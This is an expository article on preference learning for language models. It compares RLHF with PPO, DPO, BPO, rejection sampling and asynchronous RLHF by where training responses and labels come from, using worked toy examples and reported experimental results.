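# Classifying preference learning methods by where their responses and labels come from

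## Preference data, reward models and direct methods

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers usually apply it after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to follow instructions by imitating examples. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as clarity or tact. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a second model to the judgments, then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the judgments, without the second model.

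Researchers mostly classify preference learning methods by their training procedure, but the data also vary. A person or a model writes the two responses, a person or a model judges them, and each step happens either before or during training. A developer can change who does each step, or when, without changing the training procedure, and much of the argument over whether RLHF beats DPO depends on these choices.

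### One comparison

Suppose there are two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Response A explains in four plain sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same explanation and adds the scattering formula. A labeller, in this case a person, prefers A. The dataset gains one record containing the prompt x, the preferred response A and the rejected response B. The record doesn't show how much better A is, whether A is good, or whether B is incorrect.

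The language model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. The current policy is the policy with its parameters at the training step being discussed.

To get from verdicts to something a computer can optimise, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score r(x, y), also called its reward, and that the probability of a labeller preferring A to B is

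P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A labeller who saw this pair a hundred times would pick A about 73 times. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. A reward therefore has no absolute meaning, and the data can determine only how responses to the same prompt compare. The model also assumes that one number per response accounts for every comparison, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists such intransitive preferences among the ways real judgments depart from the theory.

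### What both routes try to maximise

Suppose for a moment that the rewards are known. The obvious aim would be a policy whose responses have the highest expected reward. In practice the rewards come from a fitted model with errors in it, and a policy that chases them without limit will find responses that exploit the errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. The objective becomes

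maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the expectation E runs over prompts from a dataset and over responses y drawn from π. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as π puts probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The constant β sets the price of moving.

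A toy case shows the trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy. Let A and B be the only possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, let the reference policy give each a probability of 0.5, and set β to 1. A policy identical to the reference has an expected reward of 0.5 and no divergence penalty, so it scores 0.5. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so it scores 0.31. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.73, which yields an expected reward of 0.73, a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.62. With β at 0.5 the best probability for A rises to 0.88, and with β at 0.1 it is nearly 1. Even a policy that maximises this objective perfectly therefore still produces the worse response some of the time, unless β is very small.

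### RLHF with PPO

The first way to get a good policy is the standard example of a reward-model method. It fits an explicit scoring model to preferences, then trains the policy to score well under that model.

Developers start from the supervised fine-tuned model and collect records like the one above. They then take a language model, attach a small output layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, and train it to minimise

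−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

over all the stored pairs. For the sky question, a reward model that scores A and B equally has a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 in the right direction brings the loss down to 0.31, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction raises it to 1.31. Lambert reports that the usual practice is a single pass over the data, since the model overfits with more.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, classically with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This stage does not use responses A and B. The program draws a prompt from a dataset, perhaps the sky question again, and the current policy writes a new response, C. The reward model scores C, and the frozen reference policy computes the probability of C, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. At each token, a value model estimates how much reward will follow. The "advantage" is the reward that actually followed minus this estimate.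 Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes more than one gradient step on each batch of responses; one to four is common, according to Lambert. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. It also clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as probable as when it was sampled. PPO therefore trains on responses from the current policy or from one a few updates old, and it limits how much their age can affect training.

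RLHF with PPO uses two sets of responses. Stored, labelled pairs are used only to train the reward model. The policy then writes new responses during training, and the reward model scores them. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning when it trained InstructGPT, whose methods it largely reused for ChatGPT. Lambert points out that the InstructGPT paper does not document whether prompts were reused between stages. Even if a prompt is reused, the policy writes a new response to it, and no person compares that response with another before the policy trains on it.

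Any description of "the data" in an RLHF run has to specify whether it covers the stored preference pairs or the samples the policy generates. Describing the pairs does not explain how the samples were generated, and training updates the policy's parameters using those samples.

### DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, derives a training loss for the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling. The short derivation, outlined below, shows what happens to the second set of responses. Lambert writes out every step in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

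For a single prompt, the objective asks for the policy that maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over its own responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β.

Now define Z(x) as the sum, over all possible responses y, of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the terms of that sum add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution:

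π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and π_opt, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with the probability of each response reweighted according to its reward.

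As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gets round the obstacle by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. In the toy case, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73, against a reference of 0.5, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.38. For B the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.5, and the logarithm is −0.62. The difference between the two logarithms is 1, which equals the original reward gap.

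What remains is to put the policy in training in the place of π_opt and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. For a record in which the labeller preferred A to B, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] ).

The expression β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each gradient step raises the probability of A relative to B, with larger steps for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

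With β at 0.1, an implicit gap of 1 requires the odds of A against B to grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this growth because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If A has 200 tokens, it is enough for each to become about 5 per cent more probable while B's probability stays the same.

The DPO loss needs only the probabilities of A and B under the policy and the reference policy, so training doesn't require any new responses. A developer can compute the reference probabilities once, in advance, and store them. DPO uses the stored pairs both as information about what labellers prefer and as the texts whose probabilities training adjusts, whereas RLHF with PPO uses a separate set of responses for each purpose.

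The loss depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided B falls further. Lambert describes this as a common outcome of DPO training. The lost probability may shift to responses outside the stored pairs, which no labeller has judged. A method that samples during training would at least generate and score such responses.

Direct methods train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model, and DPO is the most widely used. SLiC came slightly earlier, and IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry step with a different function of the preference probability to guard against overfitting. All three can train on the same preference data as a reward model. In theory, direct methods and reward-model methods produce the same policy, under conditions that real training does not meet. DPO originally used stored pairs, but its loss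 can be applied to any labeled pair, including one the policy has just generated.

### On-policy and off-policy, online and offline

Two pairs of terms from reinforcement learning describe these differences, and both are older than language-model training. In the original setting, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation.

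On-policy learning improves a policy using experience that the same policy generated. Off-policy learning uses experience from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, which may be an older version of the agent, another agent or a human demonstrator. For a language model, on-policy training means training on responses sampled from the current policy, although Lambert notes a looser use for preference data, in which responses from the same family of models also count. By the strict definition, PPO is on-policy at the first gradient step on each batch and very slightly off-policy at the next few. DPO on stored pairs is off-policy, except at the first gradient step if the starting model wrote the pairs.

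An online learner can still interact with its environment, so it can try an action and see what happens. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this data as collected once by some behaviour policy, possibly an unknown one, and never altered during training.

The distinction between online and offline learning is easy to confuse with the one between on-policy and off-policy learning, partly because the textbook picture of online learning is also on-policy, in which the current policy acts, learns from the result and acts again. Levine and colleagues present this picture alongside a case that is online but off-policy. In that case, an agent keeps acting in its environment and learns from a buffer of everything it has experienced since training began, most of which comes from older versions of the agent.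 According to Levine and colleagues, many algorithms that work well with old experience do badly when they have nothing else, because the new policy drifts towards actions that the dataset does not cover and there is no new data to correct its errors about them.

The environment is harder to identify for a language model than for a robot. When a model responds to a single prompt, the response changes nothing that the model has to deal with afterwards, and the model gets back only a judgment of the response's quality. The environment must therefore be whatever provides that judgment. In RLHF, this could be either the human labelers or the reward model trained on their labels.

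One candidate for the environment is the reward model, which scores each new response during PPO, much as a game returns a score. Lambert gives it this role in the training loop, but notes that an ordinary environment's reward is fixed, whereas developers learned this one from preferences. On this reading, RLHF with PPO is online because the policy can get a score for any response it generates.

The other candidate is the human judge, whose preferences the training is meant to serve. Response C got its score from a model fitted to old comparisons. If that model overrates short answers and C is short, PPO will not reveal the mistake. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) takes this view. It classes PPO on a learned reward model as offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains inside a model built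 from a fixed dataset, and likens DPO to offline methods that don't use such a model. *Direct Preference Optimization* also uses "online" and "offline" to describe the labels. It contrasts dueling bandits, an older framework in which preference labels arrive online as the learner acts, with learning from human preferences, which usually relies on a fixed batch of labels collected offline.

A project that sent response C back to a person and added the verdict to its data would count as online whether the environment is the reward model or the human judge. For the ordinary pipeline, the classification depends on which of the two is treated as the environment. If it is the reward model, PPO is online and DPO on stored pairs is offline. If it is the human judge, both are offline, and they differ in that PPO trains on responses the policy has just written.

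## Which model writes the responses

Whether a policy is training on responses it has just written depends on which weights produced the text and how long ago, not on how one defines the environment. A training program can log both the weights and the time. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, treat the source of the data as separate from the algorithm, since methods such as PPO and DPO can each learn from fresh or stored text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort all training after pretraining by whether the current model or something else produced the text, which they call "trajectory provenance".

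A two-way split is too coarse for preference learning because it groups text from the starting model with text from an unrelated model. The starting model usually also serves as the reference policy, so its probabilities appear in the loss, while the unrelated model's do not.

### Three response sources

The response source is the policy or person that wrote a response. A reader can identify it by comparing the writer's weights with the weights the training run uses.

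The source is the reference policy if the frozen model in the KL penalty or in the denominators of the DPO loss wrote the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes its method this way, with the reference policy writing two responses to every prompt and people then labeling them.

A response's source is the current policy if the policy being trained wrote it, using its parameters at the time. Training on the response is on-policy if the policy has not been updated since. Otherwise the response has a lag, which is the number of training updates between when it was written and when it is used. An earlier version of the policy from the same run therefore counts as a current-policy source with a lag.

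Every remaining writer is an "other policy", whether it is another model, a mixture of models or a person. The SHP dataset holds 385,000 human preferences between answers that people wrote, according to Gao and colleagues. Often the exact writers are unknown. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, attribute human preference data in general to "mixed unknown policies", which can include the starting model, versions of the policy and other developers' models. "Other policy" is the safe classification when there is no record of the writer.

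The same weights can also produce different distributions of text under different sampling settings. For example, a low temperature makes a model favour its most likely tokens. An exact record of the source would include the settings.

### What a labelling budget buys

In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. A program makes a pair by drawing two responses independently from one source. The chance of getting B and C, in either order, is twice the product of their probabilities. For the reference policy below, that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 6 per cent.

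| Source | Probability of A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Same response twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 36% | 12% | 6% | 46% |
| Current policy | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 12% | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Other policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.5% | 9% | 9% | 81.5% |

Out of 1,000 labels, about 60 compare B with C if the reference policy writes the responses, 300 if the current policy does and 90 if the other policy does. If labellers were evenly split between B and C, the standard error on the estimated split would be 6.5 percentage points with 60 labels and 2.9 with 300. The current policy produces B or C 80 per cent of the time, so this comparison is relevant to most of its responses. When the reference policy writes the responses, most of the useful labels compare A with B, although the current policy has mostly stopped producing A.

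A developer could discard identical draws and sample again until the two responses differ. The share of B and C pairs then rises to 11 per cent for the reference policy, 48 per cent for the current policy and 49 per cent for the other policy. The current and other policies now produce this pair about equally often, but the other policy almost never produces a pair of A and B. Real responses are long enough that exact repeats are rare, but a source that keeps writing nearly the same thing still wastes labels in the same way.

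### The initial shift and the gradual shift

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the distribution shift between stored responses and the current policy into two parts. The initial distribution shift is the difference between the model that wrote the dataset and the model that training starts from. The gradual distribution shift is the difference between the starting model and the current policy, which grows during training. If the starting model writes the data, only the gradual shift remains.

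The two can cancel as well as add. Suppose the other policy in the table wrote the dataset and the reference policy is the starting model. The KL divergence of the other policy from the starting model is 1.76 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Training has since moved the policy towards C, which the other policy nearly always writes, so the other policy's divergence from the current policy is only 0.37. The starting model's divergence from the current policy has risen from zero to 0.50. At this point in training, the other policy's responses are therefore closer to the current policy than the starting model's are. The dataset still gives fewer comparisons of B with C than fresh sampling would, because the other policy so often writes C twice.

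Guo and colleagues checked for a shift using GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, and a preference dataset built from its outputs. For each prompt, they took the response labellers preferred and a random one labellers liked less, then generated a third with PaLM 2-S, a later Google model. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to the PaLM 2-S response than to either of its own.

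This is evidence of an initial shift between two quite different models, but not of the gradual shift, because GPT-2 Large did not change between measurements. Guo and colleagues also don't mention correcting for length, and longer responses usually have a lower total log-probability regardless of their source.

A high probability also does not prove that the policy wrote the text. In the toy case, the current policy assigns its own responses an average log-probability of −1.03, responses from the other policy −0.76, and responses from the reference policy −1.40. The other policy's responses score highest because it concentrates on C, the current policy's most likely response, whereas the current policy also writes the less likely A and B. A record of which weights generated each response is a more reliable guide to its source than any of these scores.

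### Response lag

Fresh and stored responses from the policy are the ends of a scale, and a developer picks a point on it by deciding how often the policy writes new ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, describe the simplest cycle. If the writer's weights are refreshed every S updates, the lag climbs from 0 to S − 1, drops back to 0 and averages (S − 1)/2. For a run of 600 updates this gives:

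| When the policy writes new responses | Range of lag | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Before every update | 0 | 0 |
| Every 4 updates | 0 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Every 300 updates, in two rounds | 0 to 299 | 149.5 |
| Once, before training | 0 to 599 | 299.5 |

PPO with four gradient steps per batch belongs in the second row. In the last row, the starting model writes all the responses. If that model is also the reference policy, the scale runs from one response source to another, because reference-policy responses are the oldest responses the policy could have written. Responses from an unrelated model don't belong on the scale, because the number of updates since they were written doesn't measure how far their writer is from the policy.

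Even for the policy's own text, lag is only a proxy for distance. Song and colleagues point out that lag counts updates, while the change in the parameters also depends on the learning rate and on whether successive updates point the same way. They tested this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. On two small Llama models, the largest learning rate that kept training stable fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. The same lag limit may therefore allow much more drift in a run with a higher learning rate.

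One response can also have several lags. If a system loads new weights while the model is writing a long response, the beginning and the end come from different versions of the policy, as *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) therefore record a version number for every token and average the lags. Suppose version 10 writes the first 600 tokens of a response and version 11 the remaining 400, and the trainer uses the response when the policy has reached version 14. The mean lag is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.6 updates. Li and colleagues separate the part that builds up during writing, here 0.6, from the 3 updates that the finished response spends in a queue. This distinction matters because a developer can shorten the queue by discarding surplus responses, but discarding the responses that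 took longest to write would mostly remove answers to hard problems.

Training can be off-policy even with a lag of zero. Large systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they do the arithmetic in a different order and round it differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, because of this mismatch, nominally on-policy responses are off-policy by the strict definition.

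Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured this gap in a related kind of training, in which a teacher model scores every token that a student writes. They put the effects of old weights, low-precision arithmetic and ordinary numerical differences on one scale, the KL divergence per token between the writer and the model in training. With an unmodified generation program in 16-bit arithmetic, the divergence was 0.0008 nats per token. That is small, but at that rate it adds up to 0.4 nats over 500 tokens. This divergence is more informative than lag where a developer can compute it, but anyone can read lag off a training schedule.

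### Asynchronous RLHF

Developers accept some lag because waiting for fresh responses slows training. Lambert describes synchronous training as the default, in which the policy writes nothing new until the labeller has scored the last batch and the trainer has updated the parameters. One very long answer can hold up the whole batch. Lambert adds that a looser schedule would make it easier to spread training over several data centres, since the machines that write responses would need new weights less often.

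In *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), some processors generate responses with the current parameters while others train on the batch the policy generated one step earlier. When the training step finishes, the generating processors receive the new parameters, and both groups start on their next batch. The policy therefore always trains on responses generated by parameters that are one update old. A reward model scores the responses as they arrive.

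Separating generation from training also lets each use software made for it. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM, a library built for generation, produced text with a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular library that can also train models.

"Asynchronous RLHF" mostly uses online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses, the reward model ranks them, and the policy is trained on that ranking with the DPO loss. The first experiments trained models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At each size, the asynchronous run matched the synchronous one on win rate and on drift from the starting model, and at 2.8 billion parameters it finished 25 per cent faster. Later experiments trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with human-written ones, and trained Rho 1B on school mathematics problems.

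| Task and measure | Before this training | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Compute time, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, wins against human answers | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 and 142 |
| Mathematics, problems solved | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 and 129 minutes |

The method cut the time taken by Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot run by 38 per cent and by their mathematics run by 41 per cent. They report the runs as 38 and 68 per cent faster, but those figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a cut in time and the second a gain in speed.

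The source of the saving also differs between experiments. In the summary runs, the synchronous baseline wrote its responses with the slower training library, so the comparison combines the effects of faster software and of overlapping generation with training. In the chatbot runs, both versions used vLLM on one processor and trained on seven, and the synchronous version left one group idle while the other worked. This comparison isolates the effect of overlap, so it is better evidence that a lag of one update can be worthwhile.

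To study lags larger than one, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy write enough responses for N updates at a time, with N between 1 and 64. Results generally worsened as N grew, though N = 2 was close to N = 1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, kept reinforcement learning stable with responses 128 steps old, but they had to lower the learning rate whenever a few old responses began to dominate the updates.

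### When the reference policy moves towards the responses

The test for the reference policy compares two sets of weights, and developers can change either. *Direct Preference Optimization* expects many users to start from a public dataset without access to the model that wrote its responses. It recommends that they first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses, then use the result as both the starting model and the reference. This reduces the initial shift, but the source is still an other policy because different weights wrote the responses. The gradual shift still begins with the first update.

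The new reference also doesn't exactly match the model that wrote the responses, because it is trained only on the preferred ones. Suppose the original model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labellers always prefer C to B and B to A. If the dataset includes every pair, even those with two identical responses, the preferred response is C in 19 per cent of pairs, B in 45 per cent and A in 36 per cent. A model that imitated the preferred responses perfectly would therefore write C almost twice as often as the original model did. This shift towards responses that labellers prefer may be welcome.

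A second way to close the gap is to reset the reference. At the start of each round, the developer copies the current policy into the reference and has it write new responses. At first, the responses come from both the reference and the current policy, because the two are the same model. After the first update, the writer is still the reference policy, but it is now the current policy with a lag of one. Both descriptions are correct, so a description of the method should state the lag and when the reference changes.

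Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *BPO* that the policy should stay close to whichever model wrote its training data, which they call the behaviour model, and that a reference fixed at the start is the wrong one to use once the data come from later versions. In BPO, the policy writes a batch of responses every K updates, and the version that wrote them serves as the reference until the next batch. With a single batch, this is DPO on stored responses from the starting model. With K = 1, the reference changes at every update.

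Xu and colleagues tested BPO on Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, and gave each method the same number of preference labels. The percentages below are win rates against human-written text, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Lag | Reference | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored responses | Up to the whole run | Fixed | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| DPO, new responses at every update | 0 | Fixed | 77.2% | 90.6% |
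| BPO, two rounds | Up to half the run | Reset once | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| BPO, new responses at every update | 0 | Reset at every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

The step from DPO on stored responses to BPO in two rounds changes both the lag and the reference, so that comparison doesn't separate their effects. The two DPO rows differ only in lag, and removing it adds 5.2 points on summaries and 8.4 on helpfulness. With new responses at every update, DPO and BPO differ only in the reference, and moving it adds 12.3 points on summaries and 2.9 on helpfulness. Moving the reference therefore helped more on summaries, while removing the lag helped more on helpfulness.

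BPO still outperformed DPO when Xu and colleagues gave DPO a fixed reference that BPO had already trained to convergence, so the reset doesn't seem to help only because later versions of the policy are better models to stay close to. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. A moving reference lets the policy change more from its starting point, and some of that change may only raise this reward model's scores.

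Resetting the reference to the current policy at every update returns every implicit reward to zero, so DPO's gradient weights all pairs equally, even those the policy already ranks correctly. The loss also no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. BPO was unstable with one set of LoRA weights (small add-on matrices trained in place of the full model) and deteriorated early in the run. Xu and colleagues fixed this by training five sets and merging them, but using a slow running average of the policy as the reference did not help.

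### When a filter chooses among the responses

In all the cases so far, every response the source writes goes into a pair. Liu and colleagues' statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) filters the responses first. It aims to train on responses from the optimal policy, which maximises reward minus the KL penalty. That policy can't be sampled directly, so RSO approximates it by filtering the starting model's responses with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

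For each prompt the starting model writes 64 candidates. The program accepts a candidate y with probability

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted. It continues until it has eight, and the reward model labels pairs of them for training with a direct loss.

Suppose the starting model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1.10 and 2.71, and β is 1. The acceptance probabilities are then about 0.07, 0.2 and 1. Of 1,000 candidates, 40 of the 600 As, 60 of the 300 Bs and all 100 Cs are accepted. The 200 accepted responses are therefore 20 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 50 per cent C. This is the optimal distribution in the derivation of DPO, which reweights the starting model by exp(r/β). The current policy in the earlier table has the same distribution, although it wrote none of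 these responses.

If we classify RSO by which model's weights generated the responses, its source is the reference policy, and the responses fall further behind the policy being trained as training goes on, as any stored responses do. If we classify it by distribution, the accepted responses may resemble those of a much better model. A useful description therefore has to give both the model that wrote the responses and the filter that selected them. β sets how strict the filter is. A very large β accepts everything and leaves the starting model's distribution unchanged, while a β near zero accepts only the candidate with the highest reward. How well the accepted responses imitate a better model's also depends on how good the reward model is.

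RSO filters responses sampled from the starting model, so it can shift weight towards that model's better answers, but an answer the model hardly ever writes will usually be missing from the pool. If the model produces a certain kind of response once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 candidates has a 47 per cent chance of containing one. At once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 6 per cent.

Liu and colleagues justify the effort by arguing that maximum likelihood estimation of the optimal policy needs pairs from that policy. This seems too strong. As they note, the Bradley-Terry equation holds for any pair of responses, whatever distribution it came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, any source that covered all the responses would work. The case for RSO is that data are limited, and they are more useful when they consist of responses a good policy would write.

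Filtering can change which responses are compared, even when the current policy writes them all. In one variant of asynchronous RLHF, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy write four responses and kept only the highest and lowest scoring. This variant reached the same win rate as the synchronous version 2.5 times as fast, but the model drifted further from its starting point. With the current policy from the toy case, and rewards that rank C above B above A, the same filtering raises the share of A and C pairs from 20 to 54 per cent. Both responses in such a pair are on-policy, but the pair is not a typical sample of what the policy writes.

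### When a pair has two authors

Each response has its own source, and the two responses in a pair can have different ones. To train the reward model for their chatbot, Noukhovitch and colleagues took prompts with a human-written answer and had the fine-tuned starting model write three more answers to each. The four answers make six pairs, of which three contain only model answers and three include the human answer. Guo and colleagues call training on a pair on-policy only if the current policy wrote both responses. It is sensible to apply the same rule to the other sources and assign a pair to a single source only if both responses came from it. A mixed pair should be recorded with both sources.

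When pairs mix human and model responses, a reward model can learn to recognise human prose instead of what makes an answer better. GPT-4o, which labelled the pairs, preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to human ones only 31.8 per cent of the time on test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, a reward model could get about two-thirds of the mixed pairs right just by recognising the human answer. That would not help it with pairs in which the model wrote both responses, or later, when it has to rank two responses from the policy.

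## Who labels the responses, and when

Besides who wrote each response and when, a description of preference data has to cover what labelled the response, when it did so, and when the labeller last learned from people. Without these details, we can't tell how far to trust the label.

### Kinds of labeller

People are the obvious labellers, since the training aims to serve their preferences, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four short texts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 46 per cent of the Reddit summaries.

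A learned reward model can cheaply label millions of responses, including ones that no person has seen. It extrapolates these labels from the human comparisons in its training data, which are the only evidence about preferences behind them.

A language-model judge is a model that a developer prompts to compare two responses or score one. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a version in which the prompt contains a criterion, the judge answers true or false, and a response that meets the criterion earns a fixed weight. If the criterion for the sky question were that the answer contains no formula, only response A would earn the weight.

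Changing what a judge rewards takes only a new prompt, whereas a reward model would need new labels and retraining. When Guo and colleagues prompted their judge to favour short responses as well as helpful ones, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and to 40 when they asked for very short ones. People's average rating also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.26 for the policy with the shortest responses, barely above the starting model's 3.19. A judge's scores can also depend on the order of the responses in the prompt, so Guo and colleagues scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge's information about preferences comes from its own training, and larger judges generally produced better policies in these experiments.

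A rule-based checker runs a fixed test, such as comparing a final answer with the known correct answer or running a program against test cases. It can add information that neither the policy nor its labellers had, because a program may fail a test that everyone expected it to pass. For the sky question, a checker could confirm that an answer has fewer than 100 words, but not that a ten-year-old would understand it.

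The policy can also label its own responses, either by acting as a judge or through the probabilities it assigns. This needs no second model but adds no outside information. It could still help if the policy judges answers better than it writes them. Guo and colleagues find the idea promising because judging and writing are different tasks, but point out that the judge then has to be the same size as the policy.

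### The age of a label and the age of the labeller's knowledge

A stored label is one the labeller gave before training began. A live label is one it gave during training, to a newly written response. Neither term indicates how recently the labeller learned from people. The retraining interval of 200 updates in the table below is only an illustration.

| Method | When the labeller gives the label | When the labeller last learned from people |
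|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored human comparisons | Before training | People gave the labels themselves |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | During training | Before training |
| PPO with a reward model retrained every 200 updates | During training | Up to 199 updates earlier |
| Online DPO with a language-model judge | During training | When its developer last trained it on human feedback |
| A person compares every new pair | During training | People give the labels themselves |

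In RLHF, a frozen reward model labels every response during policy training, but the human judgments it was trained on may be months old.

Papers often treat the date of a label and the date of the knowledge behind it as the same. A table in Guo and colleagues' paper marks iterative DPO, in which a fixed reward model labels new responses, as having online feedback. The caption adds that the reward model gets no feedback on those responses. Both statements are right, because the labels are new but the reward model was trained earlier.

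The age of a labeller's training data matters mainly because it indicates which responses the data covers. A developer could buy new human labels for the starting model's old responses and retrain the reward model on them. The labels would then be recent, but they would cover the current policy's responses no better than the old labels did. The date hardly matters for a rule-based checker, because a correct answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct as the policy changes.

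### Why a frozen reward model meets unfamiliar responses

Suppose the starting model puts a joke in one answer out of every 1,000. Among 1,000 stored pairs, about two will include a joke. If the reward model overrates jokes, reinforcement learning will make them more common, perhaps until half the policy's answers contain one. The reward model will then be scoring jokes in half the policy's answers, although only about two of the comparisons it was trained on included one.

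*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the general problem that optimisation moves the policy away from the model that generated the reward model's training pairs, so the reward model must score responses unlike those it was trained on. This distribution shift is separate from the one between stored responses and the policy, and sampling new responses removes only the latter.

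Training also favors responses that the reward model overrates. If 16 equally good responses are scored with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring response will have an average error of about +1.8. A policy that learns to write more responses like that one is partly learning the error. The KL penalty limits this effect but does not correct the scores.

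Guo and colleagues tried to measure the damage by training two policies with online DPO. One used labels from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and the other used labels from a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels for stored responses. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30 per cent of comparisons against the other. That fits the account above, but the reward model may also have mispredicted PaLM 2-L's labels on responses like those it was trained on, and this comparison doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

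### Collecting new human comparisons

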